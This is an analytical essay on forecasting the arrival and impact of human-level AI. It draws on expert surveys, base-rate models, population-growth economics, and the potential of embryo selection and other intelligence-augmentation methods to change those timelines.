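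A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the probability of success within 10, 20 or 50 years. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. The difference went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

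The survey questions about the wait used only fixed periods of 2 and 30 years. If the same effect applies here, researchers asked to name a number of years would have given shorter waits.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) addresses the wording problem by pooling answers to the task and occupation questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range reflects what the researchers believe more fairly than either headline date, though it is not much use for planning.

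### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports panel members' forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system is compared with how well people performed in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the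 equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100 and, assuming it does, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, on the same assumption, expected it in 2047.

Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 makes the forecast dates earlier. If the chance of that is 80%, an overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast passes 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057.

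These dates belong to the second reading. But the panel also forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave a 70% chance of at least level 8 and a 35% chance of at least level 9. The Industrial Revolution presumably belongs around those levels.

Their chance of AGI by 2039 was only about 20% (a quarter of 80%). The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but a fair number of experts seem to expect AI to transform the world before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. For them, the interval from AGI to transformation would be negative.

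### Laplace's rule

A forecaster who distrusts expert opinion can instead estimate a probability from past outcomes. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the proportion of successes.

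After *n* years in which nobody has built human-level AI, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that somebody will do so next year, and (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that nobody will. To find the chance of *m* more years of failure, multiply the yearly chances together:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success within *m* years is one minus this, or *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

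AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so *n* is now 70. The chance of success within another 70 years is 70/141, or about 50%. Counting instead from the first humans, about 300,000 years ago, lowers that chance to about 1 in 4,300.

The low figure is silly because it counts Stone Age years as failures to build AI, when people weren't trying and had no computers. A year without success is evidence only if success was realistically possible that year. This makes 1956 a much better starting date, though one could also argue for 2000 or later, because earlier computers were too weak for failure to mean much.

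The 50% is also a problem. Someone applying Laplace's rule in 1956, before any research had taken place, would have set *n* to zero and put the chance of human-level AI at 50% within a year and 10/11, or 91%, by 1966. The rule is useless for the main interval for the same reason. Human-level AI has not arrived yet, so *n* is again zero, and the rule would give a 50% chance of a transformation in the first year and the same chance of anything else that has never happened in a world with human-level AI.

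### Counting research as well as years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, repaired the rule by choosing a more sensible chance of success for the first year. If that chance is 1 in *X*, the simplest version of the new rule gives a probability of *m*/(*n* + *m* + *X* − 1), and the chance of success in the first *X* years is roughly 50%. Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2.

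To choose *X*, Davidson looked at comparable projects, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. These suggested a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as a central figure. The choice matters a great deal when applied to the 70 years since 1956:

| Chance in the first year | Chance within the next 70 years |
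|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 300 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |

With the central figure, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. That drop is too small to justify thinking that human-level AI is very unlikely in the next decade. Anyone who thinks so must have expected from the start that it would take centuries.

Years are also a crude unit, since far more AI research happens in a year now than in 1960. Davidson tried counting research input instead. In one version, every fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years since the field began counts as another attempt with some chance of success. If an attempt is a 1% increase, a year in which the total grows by 10% contains nearly ten attempts. Another version does the same with the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems.

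Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when counting calendar years, 8% when counting researcher-years and 15% when counting computing power. The last two were higher because both inputs were growing quickly. Davidson gave each method a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible a weight of 10%, for an overall estimate of 8% and a plausible range from 1% to 18%. If computable physics rules out the impossible case, the 8% becomes roughly 9%.

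Counting research is better than counting years, because AI comes from ideas and experiments rather than the passage of time. But Davidson deliberately left out everything people know about AI itself. The framework describes what to believe if you had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much research took place and that AGI had not arrived. Someone who also knows that an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis should give a much higher probability than 9%. The base rate is a reasonable starting point, but by late 2026 a forecast should also take into account much more evidence about AI itself.

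### How good are the forecasters?

Experts' forecasts of human-level AI have been wrong in both directions. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from around 1972 in which 17% of 67 computer scientists expected computers to have adult human intelligence in twenty years. At a Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, 82% of those who voted thought that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than fifty years away or would never exist. Respondents to the 2012–13 survey picked cognitive science more often than artificial neural networks as a likely route to human-level AI, but today's models are neural networks.

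Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

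The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd counts one of the seven as solved in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions with results on several tests. The median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, the median prediction was 20 points too low. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress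 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that to 75%.

The experts' 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047 are probably too late. The superforecasters have the better general record, but they have recently done worse than the experts on AI, so there is little reason to give their date extra weight. In spring 2026, the same panel predicted the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

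The survey answers about the interval are less clearly too long. The forecasts that failed worst were about abilities. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. Revenue is a partial exception, since superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But if abilities keep arriving earlier than forecasters expect, while their wider effects arrive when forecasters expect, the time between the two will be longer than expected.

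Nobody can yet score a forecast of the interval itself, because the interval has not clearly begun. Better forecasters may help before then. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unknown whether they are equally good at conditional questions, such as how long the interval will last.

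## How does population growth change the estimate?

Davidson got higher base rates by counting researchers instead of years. More people do more research, so population growth should shorten the wait for human-level AI, and population decline should lengthen it. Ideas tend to get harder to find, which weakens this effect. The effect is also slow, so it could change a fifty-year forecast a great deal but barely changes a five-year one.

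### The ideas equation

Economists often model the growth of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it in essentially this form:

dA/dt = d × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and the *d* on the right-hand side is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is 3/4, they make about 1.7 times as much. The exponent β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

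Dividing both sides by *A* turns the speed into a percentage growth rate, *g*:

g = d × L^λ / A^β

If β is 3, doubling technology makes the bottom of the fraction eight times as large, so keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) takes this value from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found a β of about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is 3/4.

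In GovAI's webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, another economist, Benjamin Jones, compared research to fishing to explain why ideas would get harder to find. People caught some of the biggest fish, such as calculus, early on, and better fishermen are little help if the pond is running out of fish. Newcomers also have to learn more and more before they can add anything.

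Technology can grow steadily only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. When the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and 3% more researchers every year, technology grows 1% a year.

This result depends only on the growth rate of the workforce, not its size. Suppose the number of researchers doubled and then went on growing at 3%. Technology would grow twice as fast at first, and a project that would have taken ten years would take a little over five. But the extra researchers would also use up the easier ideas sooner. Technological growth would fall back towards 1% a year, and technology would end up about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a lead of 23 years.

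If the workforce stopped growing instead, technological growth would fall from 1% a year to 0.5% after 33 years. It would keep falling but never reach zero.

An older model by Paul Romer sets β to zero. In that model, a constant population produces constant growth in living standards, and a growing population makes that growth accelerate without limit. Charles Jones objected in the webinar that population has grown without any such acceleration.

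### Ten thousand years of evidence

Growth did accelerate for much of history, though. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) assumes that more people have more ideas, which everyone can use, and that better technology allows the world to feed more people. Population growth therefore helps to cause further population growth. The model predicts that over most of history the population's growth rate was proportional to its size, and Kremer's tests supported this.

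The economist DeLong (1998) lists the population estimates, from which one can work out the growth rates:

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million | 0.2% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million | 0.5% |
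| 1850 to 1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.8% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.7% |

The fit is loose, because in the first thousand years AD the world had more people than ever before but grew at about a third of its earlier rate.

If the population's growth rate were exactly proportional to its size, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and the population would become infinite on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that date, evidently as a joke, as Friday 13 November 2026. The pattern broke down before that date. Open Philanthropy notes that women in most of the world now have fewer children, although many people are better off.

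Unreliable data are a bigger problem than the occasional anomalous millennium. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single source, and judged most premodern growth data extremely unreliable. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found that a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

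David Roodman replied in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that growth can accelerate without being exactly proportional to size. He estimates that since 10,000 BC, the world economy's growth rate has risen by about 46% with each doubling of its size. This is a good answer about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't make the data more reliable. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit, which seems about right.

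Even with perfect data, large populations and rapid progress might be correlated only because better technology allowed populations to grow. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found evidence that technology had this effect. Before 1500, places with better technology and more productive land had denser populations, but their inhabitants were not noticeably richer.

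Kremer's best evidence that people also produce technology comes from societies that lost contact with one another when the seas rose after the last ice age. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. At the other extreme, as Jones recounts, Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years, and the small population of Flinders Island died out. There are only a handful of such cases, and the societies differed in other ways, including in the plants and animals they could farm. These cases make it likely that causation ran in both directions, but nobody can get a reliable value of λ or β from them.

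### A ceiling on progress

Jones asked what the ideas equation implies if the population shrinks for ever. If the number of researchers falls at a rate η (eta), technology approaches a ceiling, *A\**:

A\* = A₀ × (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

A₀ and g₀ are the current level of technology and its growth rate. With λ = 1, β = 3, technology growth of 1% a year and a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year, the bracket equals 4. The cube root of 4 is about 1.59, so technology rises by only 59% in total. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

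The ceiling exists because a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year can do only a limited amount of work over the whole future, equal to 100 years of work by today's researchers. If the number of researchers stayed constant, they would do that much in a century and then continue working.

Under other plausible assumptions, the total gain is larger but still limited. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, it is 91%. It is also 91% with the original values if the workforce shrinks by only 0.5% a year. Even in Romer's model, where ideas never get harder to find, technology rises by 170% and then stops.

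Approaching the ceiling takes a long time. At a decline of 1% a year, technology gets halfway there after 49 years with β = 3, or 73 years with β = 2. (Jones's paper gives 85 and 133 years, but those figures match a decline of 0.5%.)

None of this rules out human-level AI, since *A* is an average over the whole economy and one field can advance much faster than the rest. Benjamin Jones pointed out that computers improved very rapidly for decades without any visible acceleration in economic growth.

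### Hanson's innovation pause

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson calculates how much more innovation would occur before population decline brought it to a halt, and treats that halt as a deadline for developing AI. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy and that the economy will shrink once the population does. Because fertility might not recover for centuries, his calculation treats the decline as endless.

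Suppose the economy doubles every *D* years until the peak and halves every *H* years afterwards. Its total output after the peak is H/ln 2 times its yearly output at the peak. If it had kept growing instead, its total output over *T* years would have been (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) times that yearly output. Setting the two totals equal and solving for *T* gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled every 23.9 years (D) on average since 1980. If women had about 1.5 children each, the population would halve in two generations, or 60 years (H). H/D is then 2.51, the base-2 logarithm of 3.51 is 1.81, and *T* is about 43 years. Hanson expected the peak in about 30 years, so about 73 years' worth of innovation remained.

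| Halving time after the peak | Innovation left, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 58 |
| 60 years | 73 |
| 120 years | 92 |

These are not calendar years. The last 43 of the 73 would be spread thinly over the centuries after the peak.

Hanson's formula and Jones's ceiling are the same calculation. When λ is 1, the ideas equation makes technology depend only on the total research done so far, whatever the value of β. The number of researchers doubles every 23.1 years if it grows by 3% a year, and halves every 69.3 years if it shrinks by 1% a year. With those figures, Hanson's formula gives 46 years, the same time technology takes to rise 59% at 1% a year.

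Hanson thought it would be quite a challenge to build human-level AI before the deadline. That judgement now looks wrong, but the argument about population doesn't depend on it.

### When will the population fall?

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the population peak much later than Hanson did. It projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. If the peak is 60 years away, Hanson's estimate of 73 years becomes about 103.

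Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect a far earlier peak, at about 9 billion people around 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. That date would make Hanson's thirty years about right. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. The world's replacement rate is nearer 2.2 births per woman than the usual 2.1, because more people die young in poor countries. Recent figures from 37 countries show 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected, which is a good reason to expect a peak before the 2080s, though not necessarily thirty years before.

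After the peak, much depends on whether fertility recovers, and the record so far is discouraging. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but it has since dropped back below 1.5 in 32 of those 40. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reprints an abstract in which Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1.

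Still, fertility may not stay low forever. Jones mentions that groups with large families could gradually become a bigger share of the population, and gives the example of ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have averaged more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) show in *Long-term population projections* that the population's eventual size depends on when fertility begins to recover. If fertility never recovers, four-fifths of all the births that will ever occur have already happened.

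Hanson's result doesn't depend much on the decline continuing forever. With a halving time of 60 years, 28 of the 43 years' worth of innovation after the peak come in the first 60 calendar years, so a rise in population in the twenty-third century would make little difference to AI forecasts.

Hanson's assumption that the economy shrinks along with the population is more doubtful. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) finds that output per working-age adult has grown faster in countries with lower birth rates, with no loss of total output. They argue that a shortage of workers encourages labour-saving technology. But a country with a low birth rate can still use ideas from everywhere else, so comparing countries can't show what would happen if the populations of all the countries that produce ideas shrank at once.

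### More researchers from fewer people

The *L* in the ideas equation stands for researchers, and only a small share of people do research. That share can rise for a long time while the population stagnates or falls. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a calculation that attributes 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s to temporary changes, such as rising education and a growing share of workers in research. These changes can't continue forever, since the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. But they have lasted seventy years, which is longer than most forecasts of the time left until human-level AI.

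AI research is an extreme case, because the number of researchers and the money spent on their work have both grown far faster than the world's population. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, while the UN's projections imply average population growth of about 0.4% a year until the population peaks. Not all of the tenfold growth is research input, since better algorithms are partly a product of the research, but the difference is still very large.

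A small field can also recruit people from larger ones. A field with 100,000 researchers that grows by 10% a year would employ 9.7 million people after 48 years, or about one in 850 of those alive today. A shortage of money or talent might well limit its growth before then, but the size of the world's population would not.

Many people who could do research never get the chance. Kenny (2023) argues in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* that population size matters less as technology advances, because contributing to something like a Covid-19 vaccine takes years of training. In about a third of Britain's and France's African colonies, fewer than 10% of children were in primary school in 1950. Discrimination has also kept many women out of research. If the share of people who do research doubled over the next 70 years, it would offset a population decline of 1% a year over the same period.

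Kenny, however, expects progress to slow considerably, though not to stop while there are still people. Education is levelling off, researchers are getting older, and discoveries increasingly require more knowledge than one person can learn, so teams spend more effort on coordination.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that innovation enabled population growth rather than the other way round, and that much better institutions could produce more innovation than today with a tenth of the people. In the ideas equation, better institutions would raise *d*, the productivity of each researcher. A tenfold rise would certainly do the job. Hanson's post already contains a fair reply, which is that firms and governments have tried to promote innovation for a long time without much success. (Making the researchers themselves more able would also raise *d*.)

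### Which intervals are long enough to be affected?

The table shows how long the same amount of research would take three different workforces when λ is 1. β does not affect these times, because each row holds total research fixed.

| Researchers increase 3% a year | Their number stays constant | Researchers decrease 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | 11.7 years | 12.4 years |
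| 20 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 30 years | 49 years | 67 years |
| 40 years | 77 years | 148 years |
| 50 years | 116 years | never |

Population hardly matters for work that would take up to about ten years, but it can add anywhere from several years to a century to work that would take twenty to forty. If the work would take more than 46 years, a steady population decline prevents it from ever being finished.

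The answers to the 2023 survey suggested an interval of roughly 8 to 16 years. Suppose this estimate assumed that the number of researchers would grow by 3% a year. If the number instead shrank by 1% a year from the day human-level AI arrived, the interval would become about 9 to 23 years. This probably overstates the effect, since the world's population should keep growing for about thirty years on the earlier of the two projections.

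It also assumes that people still do all the research. Hanson makes an exception for human-level AI that is cheap enough, because machines could then replace the missing people, with each copy of an AI counting as an extra researcher. Population size would substantially affect the main interval only if human-level AI were too expensive for wide use, or if people had to do the remaining work.

Population decline also matters for the time until the first human-level AI, if that wait is long. Someone who thinks it will take another century of research at the familiar pace should take Hanson's deadline seriously and put a higher probability on human-level AI never arriving. The 2026 panel's median dates for AGI, 2047 and 2050, are both before even the early projected date for peak population.

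Higher birth rates would have little effect on forecasts like those, because a child born in 2027 would be only 25 in 2052. The UN attributes 79% of the population growth it expects by 2054 to today's youthful age structure.

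## How would smarter people change the estimate?

In the ideas equation, smarter researchers would raise *d*, the productivity of each researcher, so the same number of people would finish the same work sooner. Intelligence augmentation means raising human cognitive ability by biological or technical means. Parents can already buy a weak form of it for their future children. No method available today would produce many exceptional scientists. The most credible methods start with an embryo, which would take about 25 years to become a researcher.

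### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The couple can then have the highest-scoring embryo transferred first.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the possible gain in a 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. A blog post, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), gives their main figures. They assumed that siblings' genetic differences in IQ have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the standard deviation of IQ in the population. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With perfect prediction, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points,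 over choosing at random.

The gain is proportional to the correlation between the predicted and actual values, which is the square root of the share of variance the predictor explains. If a predictor explains 10% of the variance among the embryos, the correlation is about 0.32, and choosing the embryo with the highest prediction out of ten gains about 3.6 points.

| Embryos | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain if the predictor explains 10% |
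|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

Published accuracy figures usually refer to a different percentage, the share of the variance in test scores across the whole population. The spread among siblings would be 7.5 points if genes accounted for half of that variance and half of the genetic part occurred within families (15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5). A predictor that explains 10% of the total variance would then explain 20% of the genetic part. If it worked equally well within families, the best of ten would gain 5.2 points instead of 3.6.

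### How good are the predictors?

Genetic predictors of intelligence have improved. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis from 2016 and 2017, the independent researcher Gwern calculated that using the best score then available to select among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports that a newer score from the embryo-screening company Herasight explains 16.4% of the variance on a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study. On the more generous conversion, using that score to select among ten embryos would gain 6.6 points. But one round of IVF typically yields five embryos, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, and choosing among five would lower the gain to 5.0 points.

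Critics doubt that the scores predict differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early studies partly picked up genes that were common in well-off families or in ethnic groups whose members did well for social reasons. Such a score can predict which of two strangers will do better but be little help in choosing between siblings, who share a home. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that only accuracy within families matters for choosing embryos, and that scores for cognitive traits often lose a substantial part of their accuracy there. Herasight did test its score within families, on 4,642 pairs of siblings, but the company has an interest in the result. If the correlation were a quarter lower within families, the 5.0 points would fall to about 3.7.

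Marketing figures can make the gain look larger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that a rival company projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over an average embryo is only about 7 points. Outside organisations also dispute the model's accuracy.

IVF reduces the gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing and the next best may fail to implant. When Gwern included these losses for two real groups of patients, the expected gain with the 2016 score fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Gwern also doubted that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant.

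A small rise in average IQ has a larger proportional effect on the number of people at the top of the range. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a group of children gained 3.6 points on average and kept the usual spread, slightly more than twice as many of them would score above 145. But if only one birth in ten received the gain, the whole generation would have 11% more people above 145, which would hardly change a forecast of AI.

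### Repeated selection in cultured cells

Iterated embryo selection would select among embryos many times before anyone was born. In the version Shulman and Bostrom describe, a laboratory selects the best embryos, turns stem cells from them into eggs and sperm within about six months, and crosses these to make new embryos. Ten rounds would take about five years, whereas ten human generations take about 250 years. The gains would add up, although each round would tend to achieve less as the favourable variants became common.

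*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, estimates that such methods could add 50 IQ points. A polygenic score that explains a ninth of the variance in IQ has a correlation of one third with it. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. If 1% of births received this gain, that generation would have five to six times the usual number of people with IQs above 145.

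The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that genetic variants which add a little to intelligence in ordinary people still add up at ten standard deviations above average, far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived. They may, since breeders have pushed some animal traits very far, but Gwern lists the unknown effects of going to such extremes among the method's disadvantages.

The method also depends on making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which *Iterated embryo selection* identifies as the main technical obstacle. According to tsvibt, the hardest part is giving the cells the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active, because an embryo with the wrong marks will not develop healthily. Gwern thought iterated selection was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Most of those ten years have passed, and the problem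 remains unsolved.

At that price, a laboratory would have to spread the cost over many children. Shulman and Bostrom note that the children would then be less closely related to the parents who raised them and more closely related to one another. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors at the start, or would have to use some of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes. Parents might reasonably prefer a child of their own who is 4 points smarter to someone else's who is 50 points smarter.

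### Editing genes

A laboratory could also change the variants in an embryo directly instead of waiting for a good combination to turn up. Tools such as CRISPR can already alter DNA at a chosen place. Gwern objects that intelligence depends on thousands of variants, so each edit adds little but still risks damaging the cell. A polygenic score may also identify the wrong variants, because a variant can predict intelligence merely because people tend to inherit it with a neighbouring one that has the actual effect. This does no harm when choosing whole embryos, but editing the wrong variant achieves nothing.

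Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. tsvibt puts the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The editing tools would have to reach an enormous number of cells behind the skull and the blood-brain barrier, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Nobody has made a person more intelligent this way. Testing each treatment might take months or years, so a long series of experiments could easily take as long as raising a child.

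### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface reads signals from neurons through electrodes, and some interfaces can also send signals back. Existing implants have let paralysed people communicate and control robot arms. This restores abilities that most people already have. Even an implant that let people type faster would not make them much better at physics.

Bostrom was sceptical that implants would lead to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of *Superintelligence*, gives the main reasons: surgery is risky, eyes and ears already carry a lot of information into the brain, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. People could not simply download knowledge from one another either, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

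A more promising idea is to connect distant parts of the same brain with electronics that supplement its own long-range wiring. tsvibt estimates that this would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Even with enough connections, researchers would still have to find out whether the extra wiring helped people think.

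### Running a brain on a computer

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan one person's brain, work out how its neurons behave, and simulate them all together. They could then run the model faster, copy it, or try out improvements.

Mapping has advanced much further than emulation. Biologists published a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and in 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. A wiring map also leaves out much of what each neuron does. tsvibt says researchers have some understanding of processes in a neuron that take less than a second, but know little about those that take more than five seconds, which are presumably necessary for learning and sustained thought.

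An emulation of a scientist would itself be human-level AI, as in Chalmers's argument from brains to machines, so it would start the main interval. Even partial success might teach AI companies how to build a different kind of mind, and a slightly inaccurate emulation might reason well but have distorted values. For these reasons, tsvibt considers emulation the riskiest way to augment intelligence.

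### A delay of 25 years

| Route | What is missing in 2026 | Time until the first augmented researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Large gains | About 25 years |
| Repeated selection | Healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells | 25 years plus development, so perhaps 35 or more |
| Editing embryos | Many safe edits to the right variants | 25 years plus development |
| Editing adult brains | Delivery to enough cells, and evidence that it works | Development only, possibly decades |
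| Brain-computer interfaces | At least a hundred times as many connections | Development only, unknown |
| Whole brain emulation | A human brain scan and adequate models of neurons | Development only, unknown |

The 25 years allow for pregnancy, school, university and the start of research training. A few prodigies would be quicker, but many scientists do their best work later. Human-level AI might greatly speed up the laboratory work, but it could not shorten growing up to five years.

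To see how much the delay matters, suppose augmented researchers join a 50-year project after 25 years and immediately double its total output. The remaining half would take 12.5 years instead of 25.

| Time needed without augmentation | If output doubles after 25 years | If output rises tenfold after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 50 years | 37.5 years | 27.5 years |

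Even a tenfold increase in output cannot bring the total below 25 years. If the technology took ten years to develop before the first children were conceived, doubling output would shorten the total only from 50 years to 42.5. These figures overstate the time saved, because the first augmented researchers would be a small part of the workforce and would have to learn their fields.

Genetic augmentation therefore has no effect on the interval of 8 to 16 years that the surveys suggested. It could matter if the interval were several decades, but only if human researchers were still important that long after human-level AI arrived. They might be if AI remained very expensive or if governments restricted its use in research.

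The chance that augmentation comes before the first human-level AI depends on the forecast for that AI. If the AI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it had still not arrived after 25 years would be 28%. At 10% a year, it would be 7%. The experts on the 2026 panel expected it later, with an overall median of about 2057, so by their forecast a child conceived in 2027 would have slightly better than even odds of starting work before it arrives. Their dates are probably too late, so those odds are probably too high.

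### Do higher scores lead to more discoveries?

Differences in ability among scientists seem to matter. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. *SRG 4* mentions research showing that even among people in the top 1% for mathematical ability, differences in test performance predicted later careers. So extra ability probably remains useful well above the average.

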